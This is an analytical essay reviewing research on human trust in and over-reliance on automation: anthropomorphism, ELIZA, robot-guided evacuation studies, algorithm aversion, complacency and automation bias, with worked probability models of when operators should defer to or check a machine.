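The evidence on trust is also less firm than the overall score suggests. Drivers' self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the two self-driving cars. The difference in the overall score came mostly from heart rate and startle, which correlated only weakly (0.28). Staying calm when another car hits yours is not the same as failing to supervise your own car, and drivers of Iris looked away from the road no more than drivers of the unnamed car. The lower blame doesn't show that people excuse a humanlike machine's errors, because the car was not at fault in this collision.

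A much larger experiment gives more reason to doubt that humanlike features affect trust. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people take investment advice from a simulated AI adviser. They independently varied its picture (a human photograph or a computer), its name ("David" or a code such as "bot#156") and its writing style (warm or mechanical). The writing style affected how human the adviser seemed, and the photograph had a smaller, borderline effect. The name made almost no difference, with average ratings of 3.86 for David and 3.85 for the code. None of the features, alone or combined, produced a significant difference in trust.

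Yet people who found the adviser more human, whatever its design, did trust it more. The correlation was 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust. Reani and colleagues infer that design affects trust indirectly, by changing how human the adviser seems. They may be right, but the correlation could also arise because some people tend to give high ratings on any question, or because trusting an adviser makes it seem more human.

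The lack of a direct effect is only weak evidence against anthropomorphism as a cause of trust, because the designs differed so little in how human they seemed. The most human version scored only 0.57 points above the most mechanical one on a seven-point scale of human-likeness. Even if the whole correlation were causal, that difference would raise trust in the adviser's competence by only about 0.12 points, too little to detect reliably with about 157 people in each group. The result does suggest that adding a name and a face to a machine has small effects on most people. The link between seeming human and seeming competent was also weaker among participants who said they knew a lot about finance. If knowledge of the task has the same effect elsewhere, experiments on the general public will overstate the problem among professionals.

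Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, identify a confusion behind many of these disputes. Researchers use "anthropomorphism" both for human features that designers build into a machine and for human qualities that people attribute to it. A machine can have human features without people attributing human qualities to it. An engineer may recognise a robot's eyes as decoration. The reverse matters more for Sheridan, since his autopilots and process controllers had no names, faces or voices. If operators credited these machines with understanding, the cause must have been something other than human features, such as the wish to explain what the machines did.

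Operators may also credit automation with less intelligence as they gain experience with it. In *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Cohen, Demir and colleagues had 22 pairs of people fly simulated drone missions with a "synthetic pilot" that repeatedly failed. Over ten missions, the pairs tended to make fewer polite requests and to call the pilot "he" or "she" less often and "it" more often. Polite requests and human pronouns both increased in the last mission, when a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot behave deceptively. The overall statistical tests were not significant, so these trends are only suggestive. The pilot was also played by an experimenter using a restricted vocabulary, so participants who came to speak of it as a tool were describing it less accurately.

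### Social habit

People may also respond to machines as they do to other people out of habit. The classic example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described in 1966. It held typed conversations and, in its best-known form, played a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in each sentence and turned the user's words into a question or a prompt to continue. It had no understanding of the families and troubles people described. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem ignorant of ordinary facts without seeming stupid.

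Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, started a conversation with it and soon asked him to leave the room. He was disturbed by how readily people became involved with such a simple program. In 1966 he had warned that an illusion of understanding is easy to create, and that people might then credit the program with judgement.

The story shows the secretary's involvement more clearly than her beliefs. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and nobody thinks that a diary understands them. To find out what she believed, Weizenbaum would have had to ask what she expected the program to do with what she told it, such as whether it would remember her problem the next day or notice if she contradicted herself. The anecdote he reported isn't enough to establish what she expected.

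Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, tested such anecdotes with experiments. In his talk *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) described people who used social rules to evaluate computers. For example, people value praise from others more than self-praise, and they gave more weight to praise of a computer's work when it came from a different computer. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, a conference paper on the same work, reports that very slight cues were enough to prompt social responses even in people who knew computers well, and that they treated different voices as different agents. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, made the boldest claim, that everyone responds this way and that "thinking will not make it go away".

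If this is evidence of misattributed intelligence, the error is nearly universal and training can do little about it. Nass called the behaviour anthropomorphism in 1992, but in a 2000 review, *Machines and Mindlessness*, he and Moon concluded that anthropomorphism could not explain the results. Their participants agreed that computers were not people and should not be treated as people, but applied social rules to them anyway. Nass and Moon attributed this to mindlessness, meaning that a few familiar cues set off a practised routine before the person considers whether it fits. Lombard and Xu regard mindlessness and anthropomorphism as the two main explanations of social responses to technology, and think researchers can combine them.

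On Nass and Moon's account, the experiments give Sheridan's second step very little support, because someone who says "please" to a machine has made no prediction about what it can do. The behaviour would show misattribution only if people also relied on the machine for abilities it lacks. For example, thanking a car is just a habit unless the driver also goes to sleep, which would show a false belief about what the car can do.

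Habit might still matter to a busy operator. In an experiment by E.-J. Lee (2010), people working with a computer that flattered them became suspicious of its claims and were more likely to reject its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had a second task at the same time. Rejecting a machine's social signals apparently takes attention, which operators often lack in an emergency. Lee's experiment was about flattery, however, so it provides little evidence about whether people who are short of attention also overestimate what a machine knows.

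Later evidence also counts against Reeves and Nass's claim that people universally treat computers as social partners. Evelien Heyselaar (2023) repeated an early experiment about 30 years later and found that people no longer treated desktop computers this way. If the tendency fades as people get used to a technology, it should be weakest in operators who have used the same equipment for years.

### From performance to competence

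People routinely see someone do one thing well and infer a range of related abilities. A person who can land an aircraft in a crosswind, for example, can almost certainly also tell that an engine has stopped, because both skills rest on a general understanding of flying. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2017 that people make the same inference about machines, where it often fails. His example was a program that labels a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park. Anyone who could describe the picture that way could also say roughly how far a person can throw a frisbee and whether it is edible, but the image-labelling programs he was discussing could only produce the label.

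In 2020 an AI system beat a human F-16 pilot in several consecutive simulated dogfights. Cappuccio and colleagues mention this success but argue that the autonomous systems of the time could not reliably interpret human priorities or recognise which parts of a situation mattered. These systems could operate without supervision only in tightly controlled settings. A human pilot of comparable skill would have had to learn a great deal about aircraft, weather and other people, but the AI system could acquire the skill without that knowledge.

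This explanation doesn't require operators to be in awe of the machine or the machine to seem human, so it fits plain industrial automation better than the others do. It also explains why operators' misjudgements should cluster around tasks similar to those the automation already does well. People can easily assume that an autopilot that holds altitude well in turbulence will also cope with an engine failure, though they wouldn't expect it to do something unrelated, such as give medical advice.

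The driving experiment offers weak evidence of the same inference. Giving the car control of its steering and speed raised drivers' ratings of its mental abilities from 2.63 to 5.86, a much larger effect than the name and voice had. Some of that rise was justified, because a car that steers itself has to sense the road. But one of the four questions was about planning a route, which neither steering nor speed control requires. Waytz and colleagues report only the average of the four answers, so the size of the overestimate on that question is unknown.

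Beyond such hints, the argument rests mainly on examples, and familiar machines provide counterexamples. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, yet people don't conclude that it understands their finances, because they have learned how narrow it is. The inference is probably strongest for new machines and for tasks that people need judgement to do, and weaker where operators have seen what the machine can't do. Pilots rarely see those limits on ordinary flights.

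### The expectation that machines are almost perfect

Some people trust a machine for the opposite reason, because it isn't like a person. Machines don't get tired, bored or distracted, so people expect them to make almost no mistakes. In a 2002 study by the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, participants looked at pictures of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Before they had any experience with an aid, they expected an automated one to do better than a human one. Researchers have since called this ready-made set of expectations the perfect automation schema.

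Cohen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in other research. Trust between people starts with what they observe of each other's reliability and may grow into something like faith. Trust in machines tends to start as faith, perhaps because of a "positivity bias" towards unfamiliar automation, and then narrows to particular situations as users learn how the machine performs.

Expecting near-perfection from a fallible machine is clearly over-trust, but it is much less clear that this involves any belief in the machine's intelligence. People expect a calculator to be right every time because they think it follows rules without exception, which is almost the reverse of thinking that it understands. An operator might likewise reason that the autopilot is just a mechanism and that mechanisms don't make errors. That operator would accept the first step of Sheridan's argument but not the second,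 and would still trust the autopilot too much. The reasoning is flawed because a machine can follow its rules perfectly in a situation the rules don't fit.

People who expect a machine to be perfect should lose trust steeply after a single visible error, because it contradicts their expectation, while people who think the machine is wise can explain the error away. Dzindolet's participants fit the first pattern. After working with the aid and seeing its mistakes, many preferred their own judgement even when the aid was more accurate. Cohen and colleagues also cite work by de Visser and colleagues in which people at first trusted agents that looked human less than those that didn't, but trust in the humanlike agents fell less sharply when the agents failed.

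These results suggest that expecting near-perfect performance and crediting a system with too much intelligence are separate causes of over-trust, which may even work against each other. They also suggest that the expectation of perfection should be strongest in people new to a system and should not survive many visible errors, so it explains over-trust better in a novice than in a pilot with thousands of hours. But if operators almost never see the system fail, the expectation could last for a whole career.

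### Manner and names

How a machine communicates affects what people think of it, even if it has no face or personality. Parasuraman and Christopher Miller tested this in a flight simulator. Their 16 participants, some of them pilots, steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated aid monitored the engines and told them what to check when a fault appeared. The aid gave correct advice on either six or eight faults out of ten, and was either polite or rude. The polite version gave five seconds' warning, waited until the user had finished a step, and gave no advice if the user was already doing what it would have suggested. The rude version interrupted and hurried people on to the next step.

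Good manners raised both trust and the share of faults that participants diagnosed correctly. Participants made almost as many correct diagnoses with a polite aid that was right 60% of the time as with a rude one that was right 80% of the time, and the trust ratings showed a similar pattern. To check whether any interruption would have the same effect as rudeness, Parasuraman and Miller gave four more people general reminders unrelated to the step they were on. It made no significant difference whether these reminders interrupted people, which suggests that participants objected to being nagged about something they were already doing.

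Participants trusted the polite aid more although its advice was no more accurate, so good manners could plausibly lead people to overrate a machine. But participants also worked better with the polite aid, so they were partly right to value it more. It also responded to what the user was doing, which the rude aid did not, so a user who thought it was more aware of them would have been correct. Parasuraman and Miller measured trust, not what participants thought the aid knew, and described their results, from only 16 people, as preliminary.

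A machine's name can shape people's expectations before they use it. Nass and Moon describe an experiment in which people watched the same programmes on different television sets and thought the content better on a set labelled as a specialist. Unlike a name such as David or Iris, that label makes a claim about what the machine does, which may be why it had an effect when David did not.

The names of driver-assistance systems can also imply abilities that the systems lack. Eric Teoh (2020) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers about five systems that could steer and control speed together but required the driver to supervise them. Teoh told the drivers only the systems' names. When the name was Autopilot, Tesla's term, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each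 of the other names, which included Traffic Jam Assist and Super Cruise. Super Cruise was the only system designed for hands-free driving, on certain motorways. The share who thought they could safely take a nap was 6% for Autopilot and about 3% for the others.

These answers are closer to the error Sheridan described than politeness or startle are, because they are predictions about what a machine can safely do, and many were wrong. But the people who gave them were guessing from a name, whereas owners have manuals, warnings and daily experience to correct such guesses. The answers also don't show how people reached them. Some drivers may have imagined a car that understands traffic. Others may have thought that an autopilot flies a plane by itself, so a car with one must drive itself, although pilots have to supervise autopilots too.

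## How a surprising action comes to be accepted

An autopilot starts a turn the pilot did not expect. Either it is responding to something the pilot missed, or it is wrong. According to steps 3 and 4 of Sheridan's argument, operators who overrate the machine's understanding assume it is responding to something they missed and let the turn continue.

Sometimes that is the right choice. A short calculation helps to separate sensible deference from the kind that worried Sheridan.

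### When it makes sense to defer

In this invented illustration, a machine and an operator each answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether an engine has failed. The machine is right with probability p and the operator with probability q. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely.

When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The machine is right and the operator wrong with probability p(1 − q), and the reverse happens with probability (1 − p)q. The chance that the machine is right, given that they disagree, is therefore:

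p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

Suppose the operator is right 90% of the time and the machine is right 99% of the time in ordinary conditions. When they disagree, the machine is right about 92% of the time (0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009)). If the machine's accuracy falls to 70% in an abnormal situation, it is right in only about 21% of their disagreements (0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27)).

An operator who doesn't realise that conditions have changed will still assume that the machine is right 99% of the time. When it disagrees with her, she will conclude that she has probably missed something, although she is now right in almost four out of five disagreements. Her reasoning is sound, but her value for p is too high. She may credit the machine with too much intelligence, or she may have learned the value on calm days, when it was correct.

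The machine is right in most disagreements whenever it is more accurate than the operator. Unusual conditions make people less accurate too. If the operator's accuracy fell to 60% while the machine's fell to 70%, the machine would be right in about 61% of their disagreements, and she would do better to defer.

The machine's and the operator's errors are often not independent, because both may rely on the same faulty gauge. Suppose that in the off-nominal situation the operator is still right 90% of the time, but both are right 67% of the time instead of the 63% that independence implies. The machine is then right in about 12% of disagreements, down from 21%, so the operator should trust her own judgment even more when they disagree. But the chance that both are wrong rises from 3% to 7%, and in those cases they agree, so no disagreement warns her of the error.

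A disagreement between the operator and the machine can also be a sign that conditions have changed. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 11% of questions in ordinary conditions and 34% in off-nominal ones. If 5% of situations are off-nominal and the operator has no other way of recognising them, a disagreement raises the chance that she is in one to about 14%. The machine is still right in about 82% of disagreements, so one disagreement of this kind doesn't justify overruling a machine with a good record. She would do better to trust her own judgment only if other evidence, such as ice on the wings, had put the chance of off-nominal conditions above about 31% before the disagreement. A surprise can be enough on its own if the machine does something it almost never does in ordinary conditions.

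The calculation leaves out a third option, checking whether the machine is right. Even a machine that is right in 92% of disagreements is wrong in 8% of them. If a check would settle the matter, and missing an error would be 100 times as bad as taking the time to check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 1%. A high opinion of the machine may therefore justify leaving it on during the check, but it seldom justifies the uncritical acceptance in step 4. An operator who accepts the action uncritically must also lack the time to check, underestimate how bad an error would be, or be almost certain that the machine is right.

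The calculation gives the same result whether the operator supposes that the autopilot has detected traffic ahead or only knows that it is usually right, so experiments that record only whether people go along with a machine can't test Sheridan's step 3.

### Strange requests from a faulty robot

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested whether people would carry out odd requests from a robot that had already made mistakes. A home companion robot worked correctly for one group of participants and made errors for the other. It then asked participants to do several unusual things, including pouring orange juice into a potted plant.

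Participants who had seen the robot's errors rated it as significantly less reliable and trustworthy, but this made little difference to whether they did what it asked. This is a problem for Sheridan's argument. If people had complied because they thought the robot knew better, those who had watched it fail should have complied less.

Whether participants could undo the effects of a request significantly affected their willingness to comply, which suggests they gave some thought to the consequences. Someone might pour juice on a plant simply because the harm seems small compared with the awkwardness of refusing in someone else's house.

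Participants may also have trusted the people running the experiment. *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a small follow-up by Kannan, Yu and colleagues, hints at this. In this undated student project at Carnegie Mellon University, a robot called Fetch told people where to put an apple, a water bottle and some soap. The faulty version might point to the fridge for the soap. A hidden student steered the robot, but participants were meant to think it worked by itself.

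Participants who saw more faults hesitated more, and before the riskier actions they often looked to the experimenters for confirmation. Many hesitated to throw a full bottle of dish soap into the rubbish. The sample was very small and the trust ratings did not differ significantly between groups, so the project provides little evidence of how faults affect trust. But the glances suggest that participants wanted to know whether a person approved before they obeyed the robot.

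Other experiments suggest that a robot's physical presence affects compliance. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes a study by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books into the rubbish when a robot in the same room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over a video link from another room. People have no obvious reason to think a robot knows less when it is in another room, but they can refuse it more easily.

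In a study by Booth and colleagues, a robot waited outside a locked university dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food delivery robot. Fifteen people identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway, for reasons other than confidence in its judgement. However, opening a door for a robot is quite different from supervising one, since none of these people was responsible for how well it did its job.

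### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known experiment of this kind is closer to Sheridan's concerns because the robot gave advice about a danger. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire in a real building. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and asked them to follow a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. They did not tell the volunteers the purpose of the study or that a hidden researcher was controlling the robot.

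The robot led each volunteer to a conference room to complete a survey and read an article. Sometimes it went straight there, and sometimes it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw smoke and the robot, now lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way the volunteer had come in.

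In the main experiment all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. The other 16 volunteers saw different failures. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. The dark room made participants question the robot's directions, but most still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. Wagner and colleagues report that 40 followed or waited, one more than in Robinette's account. These were 27 of the 29 who had seen a failure and all 13 who had not.

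Wagner drew almost the same conclusion as Sheridan, telling the institute that people seem to think such systems "know more about the world than they really do". Participants' explanations partly support him. Most said they followed the robot because they felt it knew more than they did, or because nobody would or could program it to lead people astray. The first answer is Sheridan's step 3, or close to it. The second expresses trust in the robot's makers, and a person could give it while believing that the robot understood nothing.

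People gave these reasons after the event, so they may not have acted on them. When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% indicated that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues think participants inferred their trust from what they had just done. Someone who has to explain why they followed a robot through smoke could easily conclude in the same way that "it must have known more than I did".

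Many participants may not have noticed that the robot and the exit sign disagreed. In the survey, many said they had not seen the sign and had concentrated almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress narrows people's attention to the most obvious route, here the one the robot was pointing to. They concede that the situation may therefore fall outside their definition of trust, which requires people to realise that they have a choice. It would also fall outside Sheridan's step 3, because people who had not seen the sign had no conflict to explain away.

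Another possible explanation is that participants trusted the experimenters. Some thought the danger was part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. People tend to assume they are safe in a laboratory. In the 1960s, psychologists repeated an experiment in which hypnotised people had tried to grasp a dangerous reptile and put a hand into concentrated acid. People who were awake did the same when the experimenter asked them to, and said afterwards that they had felt sure it was safe. The volunteers at Georgia Tech had similar grounds for confidence, because the researchers had introduced the robot, told them to follow it and labelled it as an emergency guide.

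This explanation fits less well where the experimenter had said the robot was broken, although a volunteer who later saw it lit up and pointing might reasonably have thought someone had fixed it. It would help to repeat the same experiment with a cardboard arrow pointing to the back exit. If people followed the arrow as readily as they followed the robot, belief in the robot's intelligence would have little to do with the result.

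The same group had found quite different behaviour in computer simulations. In Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, people found their way through virtual mazes and chose in each of two rounds whether to use a robot guide. Some versions offered a cash bonus for speed, while in others the participant's character survived only by getting out in time. According to Wagner and colleagues, a single failure by the robot cut the number who chose to follow it by 50% in the emergency version and by 30% in the bonus version. The emergency version also made people 15.1% less likely to follow the robot from the start. In a later simulation, a robot took a roundabout route through an office before an emergency, much as in the real building, and the number who followed it also fell sharply.

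The real corridor differed from these simulations in several ways, including the smoke and the robot's physical presence. People in the simulations were also asked whether they wanted the robot's help, while the volunteers in the corridor were not. Being asked reminds people that they can refuse and gives them a moment to recall what happened last time. This difference suggests that many of the volunteers who followed the robot through the smoke never made any judgement about it.

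In the bonus version, some people who said they no longer trusted the robot still used it, because they thought bad guidance was better than none. In the calculation, they had lowered p, but their own q was even lower in an unfamiliar maze. This looks like over-trust from outside, but it may have been sensible.

An explanation from a robot can also increase compliance. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which an animated crowd went one way and the robot directed participants another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself, even when the explanation was uninformative. They seem not to have closely examined the poor reason they received. Sheridan's operators show the same lack of scrutiny slightly earlier, when they themselves supply a good reason for the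 machine's action.

### Algorithm aversion

People also reject machines that would have helped them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people became less willing to rely on a statistical model after seeing it make forecasts, even though it forecast better than they did.

In the first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read details of real applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had later ranked among their classmates. The researchers had built a model that made the same predictions from the same information. One group made 15 practice forecasts, a second watched the model make them, and a third did both. All three groups saw the correct answer after each forecast. A fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts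 or the model's on ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the actual rank.

The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had watched the model were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. The researchers found the same effect in two studies on airline passenger numbers, with 410 and 1,036 people, where participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. They found it again when 354 people chose between the model and another participant. Even people who had seen the model outperform the human were less likely to choose it than those who had not seen it, although this difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study.

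Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. Ratings of confidence, from 1 to 5, give this some support:

| Study | Model, not seen | Model, seen | Human, not seen | Human, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, against oneself | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Airlines, against oneself | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
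| Airlines, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, against another person | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

The "seen" columns are for people who watched only that forecaster. In every study, confidence in the model was lower among people who had seen it, though only slightly in the smaller airline study. Confidence in the human usually changed less, but in the last study, where the human was someone other than the participant, it fell by 0.32, close to the 0.44 for the model. Part of the apparent harshness towards algorithms may therefore come from people being lenient when they judge themselves.

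Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people who had never seen the model fail had little idea how often it would. Oddly, after watching the model, most people chose the human even though they were about as confident in the model. Their estimates of which was more accurate therefore don't explain the choice.

People's opinion of their own ability mattered too. In the remaining study, 206 people saw both sets of forecasts and worked under different pay rules. Those who earned money for being within 20 percentiles of the truth were less likely to choose the model than those under stricter rules. They were about as confident in the model, but more confident in themselves (3.20, compared with 2.67). In the calculation, this corresponds to raising q without changing p.

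### What might decide between acceptance and rejection

Dietvorst's participants knew when the model was wrong because they saw the correct answer each time. A pilot watching an unexpected turn has to decide what it means before knowing whether it is an error, so algorithm aversion is compatible with Sheridan's step 3. An operator who has repeatedly found out afterwards that a machine was wrong should be inclined to treat its next odd action as another mistake, while one who has never caught it making an error has more reason to think that she has missed something. If so, operators will least often challenge surprising actions by the most reliable machines, and deferring to those machines is usually correct.

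The evacuation experiment doesn't fit this pattern, since most of the people who saw the robot go wrong recognised its mistake and followed it anyway. But they were in a hurry, and nobody had laid out the alternatives for them. The forecasters had to choose between two options, with time to think and no emergency. In the virtual mazes, where the choice was just as plain, many people were also less willing to rely on the machine after it failed. How a choice is presented may matter as much as what people think of the machine. This is a difficulty for Sheridan's argument, in which the operator notices a discrepancy and explains it in the machine's favour.

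Refusing is also harder in some settings than in others. People in the robot experiments had to turn down a direct request, sometimes with an experimenter nearby. A statistical model isn't physically present, and a participant can reject it by choosing the other option on a form. An autopilot is more like the statistical model in this respect, so experiments with robots may overstate how readily pilots would go along with an autopilot.

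People are more willing to keep using a machine after it makes mistakes if they can adjust it. In three studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Supervisory control normally gives operators this power. A pilot can change the selected heading or altitude without switching the autopilot off, so she may keep relying on a system she knows is fallible, whatever she believes about its intelligence.

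## Over-reliance that does not depend on believing the machine intelligent

An operator can fail to correct a machine's error without having any opinion about how intelligent the machine is. She may not have looked at the instrument that would have shown the error, or she may have thought the machine was in a different mode. She may also have sensibly decided that a machine with a good record didn't need watching at that moment. Telling her how little the machine understands would not have helped in any of these cases.

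### Attention

In research on automation, complacency means monitoring a machine too little, usually because it has been reliable. Automation bias means using a machine's advice instead of finding and weighing information oneself. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that attention plays a central part in each. When several tasks compete for attention, people give less of it to the one a machine has been handling well. Parasuraman and Manzey found that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't prevent it.

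In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines. They caught far more of the automation's failures when its reliability alternated between high and low than when it stayed constant. They also monitored the automation well when they had nothing else to do. This last result is hard to explain with Sheridan's argument, because people have no obvious reason to think a machine more intelligent when they are busy.

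Metzger and Parasuraman found a similar problem among air traffic controllers. As Sheridan and Nadler describe the experiment, controllers had to watch a radar display for aircraft that would come too close together. At the same time, they accepted aircraft into their sector, handed others on, managed electronic flight strips and exchanged data-link messages with pilots. An aid predicted the courses of pairs of aircraft up to eight minutes ahead. It was highly reliable, and controllers called out conflicts sooner with it.

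In one scenario, the aid did not point out a conflict because it could not access a pilot's intention to change course. Controllers noticed this conflict very late or missed it. Eye-tracking showed that those who missed it had looked at the radar fewer times than when they faced the same conflict without the aid.

The eye movements show that these controllers looked at the radar less, but not why. They may have looked less because they thought the aid knew what pilots intended, which would be misattributed intelligence of the kind Sheridan described, or because they were busy with flight strips, even though they knew the aid's limits. The eye movements would be the same in both cases. Sheridan and Nadler present attention as an explanation that complements trust, and the experiment as they describe it doesn't separate the two. They also don't report whether the controllers who caught the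 conflict had looked at the radar less often too. If they had, looking less can't fully explain why the others missed it.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) provides better evidence that complacency doesn't require any belief about the machine. It describes a computational model of an operator, made of simple linked units whose links change in strength with learning. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect, the difference between constant and variable reliability, and the effects of task complexity and of periodically returning control to the operator. A model of this kind needs no concept of what a machine knows. Real operators may still have beliefs about the machine and act on them, but the standard laboratory results can be explained without those beliefs.

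These accounts assume that the operator's attention is on something else. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that attentional capacity shrinks to match a reduced workload, so an operator with too little to do performs worse even when nothing is competing for attention. This fits poorly with the finding that people monitored well when monitoring was their only task. But both effects could be real, since a short laboratory session is very different from a long night on a ship's bridge.

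### When checking less often is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers use the word "complacency" too freely. An operator with several things to monitor can't watch them all continuously, so even one who divides her attention as well as possible will sometimes miss a failure. To call her complacent, researchers would have to show that she checked less often than an ideal observer would. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes their objection that the word blames the operator for failing to detect signals.

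An invented example makes the argument more precise. Suppose that each check costs c, the machine fails λ times an hour on average, and an unnoticed failure costs L for every hour it lasts. If the operator checks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for half that interval on average. The total cost per hour is therefore about:

c/T + λLT/2

The first term falls as checks become rarer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when:

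T = √(2c / λL)

Suppose one minute of unnoticed failure is as bad as having to make ten checks. If the machine fails once in 10 hours, the operator should check it about every 11 minutes. If it fails once in 1,000 hours, she should check about every 110 minutes, and the average failure will go unnoticed for 55 minutes. An investigator might well call her complacent for overlooking a failure for nearly an hour, even though she had followed the ideal schedule. The total burden of checks and unnoticed failures would be a tenth of that with the less reliable machine.

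By this argument, rare checking is reasonable only when failures do little harm. Sheridan and Nadler give the example of home heating, which people can reasonably ignore until it has obviously failed. If an unnoticed failure did 100 times as much harm, the operator with the more reliable machine should go back to checking every 11 minutes.

The formula doesn't include what the machine understands, but the operator has to supply the values. If she believes the machine can handle situations that it can't, she will underestimate how often it fails and check it too rarely. Someone who has never seen it fail may make the same mistake without holding any such belief. Moray and Inagaki therefore identify some cases in which operators have made no error, but their argument doesn't explain the rest.

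Some people do seem to monitor worse than they should. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to the way people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, unlike the formula above, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. In data from earlier experiments, the model gave higher penalties to people who had constant, highly reliable automation. Whether an operator counts as complacent therefore depends partly on which model of ideal monitoring researchers choose.

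### Saving effort

People may also skip a check simply because it is a nuisance. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

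Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and participants who missed one of these made an omission error. On another six occasions it gave a wrong instruction, and following it was a commission error. The gauges or the map contradicted the aid each time.

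| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one participant followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Published percentages for this experiment differ, partly because the discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, while the group's average of 2.44 misses implies 59%. The error rates in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) agree with the averages in the table.

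The aid still improved performance overall, because it was right about most events. Participants would have done even better if they had treated it as a prompt to check the gauges before acting. The gauges were always right, so the aid was wrong whenever it contradicted them. Everyone in the aided group correctly recalled afterwards that the gauges were accurate. Even if they had believed the aid was intelligent, that would not have justified following it over instruments they knew were always right.

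Participants underestimated the aid's accuracy. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but on average they estimated both figures at about 82%. They still relied on it too much, which is the clearest evidence that over-reliance doesn't require over-trust. However, they gave their estimates at the end, and may have thought better of the aid while they were using it.

People who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). People who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more of both (r = 0.44 and 0.59), although the aid did make the group as a whole more accurate. It is unclear how errors were related to perceived reliability. According to the text of Skitka's report, people who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in its table appear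 to show the opposite.

Aviation Today reports several explanations from Skitka and her colleagues. People like to take shortcuts, and they make less effort and feel less responsible when they share a task, even with a computer. They also tend to obey authorities, and may treat a computer as one because they think it is smarter than they are. Only this last explanation resembles Sheridan's. The questionnaire had no question about what participants thought the aid knew, so there is no way to tell how much such a belief contributed.

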